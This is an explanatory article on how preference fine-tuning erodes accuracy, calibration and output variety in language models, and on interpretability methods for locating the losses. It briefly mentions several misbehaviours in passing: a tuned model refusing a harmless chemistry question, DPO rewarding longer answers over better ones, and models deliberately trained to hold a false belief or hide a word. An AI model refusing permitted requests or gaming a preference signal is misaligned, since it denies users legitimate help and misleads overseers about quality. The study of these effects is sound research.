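# Why parts of a language model forget during preference fine-tuning

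## What is preference fine-tuning, and what can a model lose by it?

Preference fine-tuning is further training of a language model on judgements, made by people or another model, of which of several answers to a prompt is better. Developers use it to turn a model that can continue any text into an assistant that follows instructions, keeps to a suitable tone and declines dangerous requests. The training adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else it has learned, so it can make the model worse at things nobody meant to change. A tuned model may translate less well, attach too much confidence to wrong answers, or give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call the drop in general ability that comes with such training the alignment tax, which ranges from large in some models to almost nothing in others.

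### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because every layer reads from it, an early layer can influence a much later one directly. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

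Leaving out some rescaling steps, a standard layer turns the residual stream $h$ into $h''$ in two moves:

$$h' = h + \sum_i \mathrm{head}_i(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention heads, often a few dozen per layer, carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Layers, heads and neurons are called components, which are parts that a researcher can examine or replace separately.

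Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that represents a recognisable property, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. An attention head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it, and a head in a later layer uses those records to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared and copies it.

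### From pretraining to preferences

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference fine-tuning usually comes third. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program tests whether the solution to a maths or coding problem is right, without using preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report how much data each stage used for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, a model with public weights and training data: 6 trillion tokens for pretraining, about 2.3 million examples for SFT, about 200,000 pairs of answers for preference fine-tuning, and about 105,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning.

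The older form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which learns from human choices to give any answer a score. They then tune the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

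Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty only covers prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so if that set contains no translation prompts, the formula doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model translates.

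Most of this optimisation uses one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) raises the probability of sampled answers whose reward exceeds a learned estimate of the expected reward, and clips each update to keep it small. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the learned estimate.

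Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) sets out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Now suppose, as the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice does, that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The awkward $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is a loss that needs only pairs of answers:

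$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, and training pushes it up.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also points out. It can therefore fall either because the preferred answer becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with a per-token version of DPO, plus an SFT term that keeps the preferred answers' probabilities steady. More than 96% of the margin between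 preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected answers less likely.

### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting here means a measured fall in an ability between the base model, as it stood before the fine-tuning in question, and the tuned model. Comparing two average scores is a crude way to find one, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others shows no change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count individual questions instead. Their raw measure $F$ is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after. On multiple-choice tests some of those flips are luck, so they subtract the share that guessing alone would produce:

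$$F_{\mathrm{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{1-\bar a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\mathrm{post}}),\;0\right)$$

where $\bar a_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\mathrm{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after, and $k$ is the number of options. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions show why this is necessary. On a quarter of the questions the first is right and the second wrong, although neither knew anything. The correction brings that quarter to zero. It assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, which real models often don't do.

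Several other changes can lower a score without reducing the model's ability. The simplest is refusal. If a tuned model declines a harmless chemistry question because it resembles a dangerous one, the grader marks the response wrong, even though the model may still be able to answer the question correctly.

A change in answer format is harder to spot. One of Yuan's tests asked the model to copy a company's ticker, a section number and a date from a passage in a financial filing. About halfway through training, accuracy under strict text matching was 62%, mostly because the model had started writing "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. A scorer that treated the two as equal put accuracy at 99%. Harmon and colleagues had the same problem with models trained with SFT on code reasoning. Some models answered with a number from the option instead of its letter, and others put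 the answer inside Python code, so the amount of forgetting measured depended heavily on how the software extracted answers.

According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), if preferred answers tend to be longer, a model trained with DPO can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. A longer answer may then reach the test's token limit before its conclusion. Yuan used the per-token loss because the preferred texts in Yuan's data were roughly 200 words long and the rejected ones about 90.

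A model that no longer answers in the requested format has still become worse at following instructions, and a user may care about that more than about the ticker. But this is a different loss from the one the benchmark's name suggests, and it probably involves a different change inside the network.

### Accuracy

The classic case is InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI tuned with RLHF in 2022 and whose makers reported falls on public language benchmarks. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed the same evaluation approach with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. Their main method sampled several answers per prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained on it, over and over. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined,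 so the moment at which training stops decides whether that ability shows a gain or a loss. (The same paper found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF recovers much of what was lost.)

Those models are old and small. Yuan's experiment is recent and unusually careful about measurement, though it has a single author, one model and synthetic preference data. Across eight training runs, accuracy on the extraction task went from 97.5% to 97.0%. Yuan had decided in advance to count a task as preserved if a statistical test could place the change within five points either way, and extraction passed. Accuracy at writing structured tool calls fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. On a third task, sorting queries under one of five labels, it fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. By the end, about 11% of outputs on this task were not valid labels, and some were made-up labels that resembled the real ones.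 Invalid outputs account for at most roughly a third of the drop. The rest of the drop came from valid labels attached to the wrong queries.

The preference data contained no examples of either label-sorting or extraction, so missing examples alone don't explain the damage to label-sorting. Yuan suggests that rewarding long analytical prose hurts a task whose answer is one short label. This remains a guess because the evidence covers only three tasks.

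Broader surveys of finished models are less alarming. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training, on 12 benchmarks. The training included continued pretraining, instruction tuning, and SFT or reinforcement learning for reasoning, but they did not isolate the preference stage. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model often improved mathematics scores substantially. They also cite a 2024 study by Fernando and others, in which SFT followed by DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early experiment in which RLHF improved scores on nearly every language benchmark tested.

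A difference of 2% also needs an error bar, which researchers often leave out. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Calibration and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

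$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are their average accuracy and confidence. Accuracy and calibration can move independently, so a tuned model may answer just as many questions correctly and still give worse warning of its mistakes.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report made the problem famous by documenting how RLHF affected the model's calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three tuned with DPO and one with RLHF. Their ECE on multiple-choice questions ranged from 14% to 20%, with Tulu, a DPO version of Llama 3.1, at 19.5%. Xiao and colleagues chose these four because they were badly calibrated, so they are not typical cases. The team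 left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B because it was fairly well calibrated in the same tests.

Their explanation is "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a faithful model would split its probability in about that proportion, but preference training moves nearly all of it to the preferred answer. The same overconfidence then appears when the model chooses among the letters A to D, including on questions where the letter it rates most probable is wrong. This explanation describes the model's outputs and doesn't identify which components produce the excess confidence. Some of the damage is shallow, since dividing Tulu's output scores by a constant cut the error to 11.3% without changing any of its answers.

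There is little public evidence either way for the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

Output variety also shrinks, though not always because of the preference stage. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety of meaning in one version of Olmo 3 and only 4% in another, where SFT had already removed 62%. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured the share of questions on which ten sampled answers all meant the same thing. DPO raised that share from 1.5% to 4.0% in Zephyr, while Tulu 3 ended at 0.5%. The Tulu family thus loses almost no variety by this measure, even though it does so badly on calibration,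 which is a reason to treat the alignment tax as several separate losses.

### Why a score cannot locate the damage

A benchmark score depends on the model's final output, to which every component contributes through the residual stream, so a lower score doesn't show which component changed. Suppose a tuned model stops giving the capital of some country correctly. An attention head may no longer carry the country's name to the position where the model produces the answer, or the neurons that supply the capital may respond more weakly. It's also possible that both work as before, but a late layer now pushes the model more strongly towards opening with a caveat. The answer scores zero in all three cases. A benchmark can also miss damage altogether, because one component may deteriorate while others supply the same information and keep the score up.

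Knowing which weights changed doesn't tell us which parts of the model forgot, either. Yuan trained only small add-on matrices in the attention parts of 8 of the model's 32 layers, 0.034% of all parameters, and left every MLP and the other 24 layers untouched. But all the layers share the same residual stream. Once the eight trained layers write something different into it, every later layer computes something different too, even if its own weights haven't changed. The 30-point fall in label-sorting could therefore show up in neurons that the training never altered.

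## How can a lost ability be traced to part of a model?

By comparing a base model with its tuned version, researchers can measure where the weights changed, where the information behind an ability is still readable in the activations, and which component brings the ability back when restored to its original state. Studies often fail to distinguish these measurements. A claim that the damage is in the late layers may rest on any of them, and they can disagree. Only the restoration experiment tests cause, because it is the only one in which researchers change something inside the model and check whether its answers change.

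In Yuan's experiment, for example, comparing weights can only identify the eight trained layers, while a restoring experiment might identify an MLP in one of the other 24, and both results would be correct.

### Where the weights changed

The simplest method subtracts one set of weights from the other. For each weight matrix $W$, the relative change is

$$\delta(W)=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

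where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is cheap and needs no test questions, only both models' weights.

But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A component multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $W$, so a change $\Delta W$ alters the result by $\Delta W x$. Even a large change doesn't affect translation if translation prompts never produce inputs in the directions that $\Delta W$ acts on, while a small change in a direction that every translation prompt uses can ruin it. Some weight changes have no effect on any input. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so if its incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network's output is the same for every input.

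Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen matrix and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The experimenter chooses which matrices get a correction, so the locations of the weight changes partly reflect that choice.

### Where the activations changed

Comparing activations gets closer to what the model computes. The researcher runs the same text through both models, records the residual stream at some layer, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

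$$\cos(h_{\text{base}},h_{\text{tuned}})=\frac{h_{\text{base}}\cdot h_{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert h_{\text{base}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied this to SFT on Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. Chopra trained four copies, one each on logical inference between sentences, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and tool calls. At layers 7, 13 and 22 of the model's 26, the similarity never fell below 0.960, which suggests that training barely changed the model.

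Chopra then looked at the same activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j f_j(h)\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(h)$ is how strongly it is active (zero for most features on any given text), and $b$ is a constant vector. Google had trained this SAE, which has about 262,000 features, on the model before Chopra's fine-tuning. When Chopra compared the lists of feature strengths instead of the raw vectors, the similarity for the inference task at layer 22 was 0.557. The raw similarity at the same training step was 0.960. For mathematics, the figures were 0.708 and 0.968.

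These numbers are consistent. A cosine of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28% of its length. Features can therefore change substantially even when the cosine is this high. Activations from different texts also tend to share large common parts, which keep the cosine high even if the rest changes, so a similarity score means little without a comparison between unrelated texts.

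The SAE figure may err in the other direction, by overstating the change. A feature in this SAE counts as active only above a threshold, so a tiny shift can switch it off. The SAE was also fitted to the model before fine-tuning and may describe the new one badly. Chopra treats any change in the features as a genuine change in what the model represents, which seems too strong. The study also covers only one small model and includes no test in which restoring a feature changed an answer.

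Counts of changed features can also mislead. Chopra concludes that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disturbs early layers, because 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method picks out unusual directions of change and keeps ten features for each, so these totals reflect only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by feature similarity, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 (similarity was 0.707 at layer 22 and 0.898 at layer 7).

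### What a probe can read

A linear probe tests whether a particular piece of information is still present. The researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a simple classifier:

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+c)$$

Training the probe adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $c$, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the labels of new texts well, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Li and others that used probing to recover the state of people and objects in a text from the activations of two older language models.

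A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. In the example of the forgotten capital city, a probe might read the right city from a late layer of the tuned model while the model still opens its answer with a caveat. The probe may also succeed partly because it learned the task from its own training labels. Fitting a second probe to shuffled labels or to the activations of an untrained network gives a baseline for how much a probe can learn this way.

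A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. If the researcher fitted the probe on the base model and reused it on the tuned one, the information may instead have moved to a different direction. Fitting a new probe on the tuned model can rule out a real loss, but only if the new probe succeeds.

### Removing and restoring components

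To test whether a component causes a behavior, researchers have to intervene on the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Using the average disrupts the model less, because zeros can put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Ablating components of the base model shows which ones an ability depended on before fine-tuning. Ablating components of the tuned model is less useful once the ability is gone, unless removing one restores the ability, which shows that the component was suppressing it.

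Ablation misses components that have backups. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, and both look unimportant.

Activation patching inserts an activation rather than removing one. Usually, the researcher runs one model on two texts, records a component's activation on one, and substitutes it during the run on the other. Prakash and colleagues extended this method to pairs of models. They studied an ability that improved under SFT, so their results aren't evidence about forgetting, but the same procedure can be run in reverse to study a lost ability.

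Prakash and colleagues wanted to know why tuning a language model on arithmetic made it better at keeping track of objects. In their test, the model reads that seven objects are in seven labelled boxes and must then say what one of the boxes contains. Picking one of the seven objects at random gives 14% accuracy. Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, reached 66%, and Vicuna, a version tuned on users' conversations, reached 67%. Two versions tuned only on arithmetic reached 82%.

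They first searched for the circuit in Llama-7B. For each candidate connection between heads, they inserted activations from a run on a scrambled version of the text and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct word, $(p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}})/p_{\text{original}}$. Working backwards from the output, they selected 90 heads. To prune the list, they measured each head's contribution with some of the others disabled, so that backup heads couldn't mask its importance. This left 72 heads in four groups. Some collect information about each statement, others determine the position of the correct object and pass it along, and the final group, the "value fetchers", retrieves the object at that position.

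Next they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output. Llama-7B kept its 66% accuracy. The same 72 heads gave 65% in Vicuna and 72% and 73% in the arithmetic models, so most of the improved ability also ran through the old circuit. Ten random circuits of the same size averaged between 0% and 1%. This is a weak control, because replacing nearly all the heads at random leaves the model unable to name any of the seven objects. It shows that not just any 72 heads would work, but another well-chosen set might work as well.

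Finally, the team gave the same text to Llama-7B and an arithmetic model, then patched the outputs of the arithmetic model's value fetchers into Llama-7B. This alone raised Llama-7B's performance to the arithmetic models' level. Patching the heads that transmit positions also helped substantially.

To study forgetting, a researcher would insert activations from the base model into the tuned one. This works only if the two models represent information in compatible ways. They evidently did here, but after heavier training, a failure to restore the lost ability might only show that the tuned model's later layers can no longer use the base model's activations.

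### How much does restoring a component recover?

The usual summary of a patching experiment is the share of the lost performance that comes back. For a set of components $S$,

$$R(S)=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}(S)-s_{\text{tuned}}}{s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{tuned}}}$$

where $s$ is the score on a test. Suppose the base model scores 80 and the tuned model 60. Putting the base model's activations back into a group of heads gives 70, so the recovery is

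$$R=\frac{70-60}{80-60}=50\%.$$

Putting them back into random groups of the same size gives 62 on average, a recovery of 10%.

The 50% would be hard to interpret without the random groups. Every activation from the base model comes from a run in which the ability was intact, so inserting almost any of them moves the tuned model back towards its old behaviour. Replacing enough of them reproduces the base model and recovers 100%, but this doesn't show where the ability was lost. In the example, a random group of the same size recovers 10%, so only the other 40 percentage points are evidence for these particular heads.

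For a fair comparison, the random groups should come from the same layers as the chosen group, because heads near the output usually affect the answer more directly than early ones. Many random groups are needed to show how much their scores vary. If one in ten of them reached 70, the chosen heads would look much less special. If the researcher picked the group because it did best among hundreds of candidates, some of its lead is luck, which testing on new questions will remove.

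The recovery measure is unstable when the loss is small. With 500 test questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points, although testing both models on the same questions reduces the error of the difference. If fine-tuning had lowered the score only from 80 to 78, one extra point after patching would count as a 50% recovery and could easily be noise.

Recoveries from separate components also need not add up. Suppose one head finds the country in a question and another supplies its capital, and fine-tuning has damaged both. Restoring either head alone achieves nothing, but restoring both recovers everything. Now suppose that only the first head is damaged. Restoring it recovers 100%. Restoring the second also recovers 100%, because its activation comes from a complete run of the base model, in which the first head had done its work. The two recoveries then sum to 200%.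 A simple check is to patch two sets together and compute

$$I(S,T)=R(S\cup T)-R(S)-R(T),$$

which is zero only if their effects add. It would be $+100\%$ in the first case and $-100\%$ in the second. Prakash and colleagues' heads behaved like the second case. Patching the value fetchers closed the whole gap between the models, although another group further upstream also closed a good part of it.

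Patching can find a component that the missing information passes through, but fine-tuning may have done the damage earlier in the model. Patching a late component can therefore restore much of the lost ability even if fine-tuning didn't change that component's weights.

### Swapping weights and learning masks

Component swapping separates these two possibilities. The researcher copies the base model's weights for one head or layer into the tuned model, then lets the tuned model compute its own activations. If the ability returns, the change in those weights helped cause the loss. In a model like Yuan's, swapping an MLP from a layer that wasn't trained during fine-tuning has no effect, since its weights are identical in both models, but patching that MLP's activation might still recover much of the ability.

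A swap that doesn't restore the ability is harder to interpret because components change together during training. An old head may receive inputs it can't use, or produce outputs that the newer layers can't process correctly. Swapping it back could then make the score worse even if its new weights are part of the problem. Swapping larger blocks creates fewer mismatched boundaries between old and new components, but locates the problem less precisely.

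Both patching and swapping leave open which sets of components to try. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads, far too many for anyone to test every combination. Learned masks turn the search into an optimisation. Each head gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its activation comes from another run:

$$\tilde a_i=(1-m_i)\,a_i^{\text{original}}+m_i\,a_i^{\text{other}}$$

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to make a chosen answer more likely, while a penalty keeps most of them at 0. At the end, each number becomes 0 or 1.

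Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking to find out what information the attention heads they studied carry. They built pairs of texts so that copying a head's output from one run into the other would produce a different answer depending on whether the head carried the object itself, the label of its box, or its position. All the value fetcher heads carried the object, and about 70% of the heads in the two middle groups carried its position. The heads had the same roles in the tuned models. Researchers comparing SFT with reinforcement learning have used a related technique, differential binary masking.

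The main danger with a learned mask is overfitting, because the mask contains hundreds of adjustable numbers. With few training texts, optimisation can select heads that happen to help on those texts. Prakash and colleagues therefore measured their selected heads on 500 new examples and repeated this with ten different samples. Even a mask that passes such a test identifies only one set of heads that is enough to produce the effect. Where heads can substitute for one another, a second optimisation run may find a different set that works equally well.

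### The same heads with different connections

A list of heads doesn't show how they work together, so researchers often describe a circuit as a graph. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) defines the nodes as activations, such as the output of a head or an MLP, and the edges as the computations that connect them. Patching an edge gives a more detailed picture than patching a node because it changes what one component receives from another without changing any other use of that output.

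Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, also studied a gained ability rather than a lost one. They used SFT to teach arithmetic to three open models with between 1.4 and 6.7 billion parameters, choosing tasks that the models did badly at first. On addition and subtraction up to 100, for example, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 47% to at least 94%.

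There are far too many edges to patch one at a time, so Wang and colleagues estimated their importance from gradients. For each edge they took the difference between its activation on the normal problem and on a corrupted one (with, say, the plus sign changed to a minus), and multiplied it by the gradient of the loss, averaged over five points between the two:

$$\text{score}(e)=\left|\,(e_{\text{corrupt}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\nabla_{e_k}L\,\right|$$

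They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and repeated this at checkpoints throughout training. The nodes stayed mostly the same, but the edges changed two to three times as fast, mainly in the middle layers. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, found that SFT mostly strengthened an existing circuit. The two results may be compatible, because Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and would have missed changes in the connections between them. Llama-7B could also already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning.

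Some of the gap between nodes and edges is arithmetic. An edge needs a node at both ends, so if 10% of a circuit's nodes drop out at random, about 19% of its edges are lost too. That gives a ratio of almost two even if no new connections form between the remaining nodes. The effect is smaller if the nodes that drop out have few edges. The 5% cutoff also adds some noise, because edges close to it can move in or out of the circuit when their scores barely change. A better measure of rewiring would count only the changed edges whose two nodes both stayed in the circuit.

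The map of changed edges was still useful. Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model again, giving extra capacity to the five layers where the edges had changed most. The model reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the same extra capacity. This supports using the map to find where a model learns a new skill, but it doesn't establish that the map shows where to repair an old one.

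*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed a circuit that works out which person in a sentence receives something. As training continued, individual components changed but the overall algorithm stayed the same. If fine-tuning had a similar effect, a researcher who ablated only the original attention heads could wrongly conclude that the ability was gone when other heads were now performing it.

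### Features that seem to belong to one model

SAEs describe one model at a time. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. On each text both models share the same feature strengths $f_j$, but every feature has a separate direction in each model:

$$h_{\text{base}}\approx b_{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h_{\text{tuned}}\approx b_{\text{tuned}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

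Fine-tuning seems to have created a feature if the feature's direction in a crosscoder has zero length only in the base model, and to have destroyed it if the length is zero only in the tuned model. Crosscoders are therefore attractive for studying forgetting, because they could in principle list what the model lost.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such features are false. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, so their results cover chat tuning as a whole and don't isolate a preference stage. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty on each one:

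$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty can produce false results in two ways. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the concept's base direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and with a different feature, or several, in the base model. The penalty may be the same as for a single shared feature, in which case it does not favour the shared one.

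To detect both, the team took each feature that appeared only in the chat model and calculated how much of it was really present in the base model's activations. They chose the multiplier $\beta$ that made the feature fit the activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\left\lVert\,\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

They then divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means both models have it. Applying the test separately to the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed shows which of the two errors occurred. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed the test.

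To fix this, Minder and colleagues kept features sparse with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the most active features across each batch of texts. With this change, most of the features that appeared only in the chat model passed the test. These features also affected the output. The researchers added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. On the early tokens of an answer, the half of the selected features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%.

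Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. All its features together closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as its features did. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now becomes active on different texts.

The features that matter most for forgetting are those that appear only in the base model, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored. The penalty applies equally to both models, though, so the same errors should occur in reverse. A feature that fine-tuning had only weakened could appear to be gone, making it hard to tell suppression from erasure. In the original crosscoder, they also found pairs of features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. Someone who counted these features separately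 would conclude that one concept had been lost and another gained when nothing had changed.

BatchTopK leaves another weakness in place. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct activations, and common features that both models share contribute most to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that it therefore overlooks the small, rare changes that narrow fine-tuning produces, even when those changes strongly affect behaviour. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta=h_{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}}$:

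$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\left\lVert\,\Delta-\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{shared}}f_j\,(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\right\rVert^2$$

A fifth of the dictionary is reserved for shared features and excluded from this sum, so only the remaining features can explain the difference. The training texts also include answers written by each model, which makes the differences easier to detect.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had trained to have some odd trait, such as treating a false claim as true or hiding a particular word. They report that adding or subtracting a feature's direction reliably strengthened or weakened the trait. They also tried this on the base models, since a direction that already works there must correspond to something the model could do before that training. But training added all of these traits, and the new loss pushes the crosscoder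 to represent differences, so it is not yet known whether the crosscoder finds lost abilities equally well.

### A feature tested causally

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) shows that a causal test of a feature can be strong but still needs careful interpretation. The study compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained to call tools. That training used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, not preference fine-tuning, and it added an ability. The study's crosscoder divides its dictionary in advance into features for the tuned model, features for the base model, and shared features.

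They picked features that were active on tool-use prompts and rarely on ordinary text, then amplified them in the tuned model:

$$h'_{\text{tuned}}=h_{\text{tuned}}+\sum_{j\in S}(\alpha-1)\,f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

Amplifying a single feature at layer 13 with $\alpha=32$ raised the share of answers that named a valid tool by 65.0 percentage points. Amplifying five shared features raised it by at most 47.5 points. This one feature therefore has a large effect on the behaviour, and comparing weights or activations could not have shown that effect.

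The 65-point gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 to 82, is the best result from a range of settings, each tested on 40 prompts. The average gain across 30 settings was about 24 points. In a separate test on 100 prompts, the tuned model named a valid tool only 19% of the time before any intervention, so a 65-point gain takes it far beyond what reinforcement learning had achieved. Amplifying a feature 32-fold shows that it can drive the behaviour, but one would have to remove the feature to find out how much the tuned model normally relies on it.

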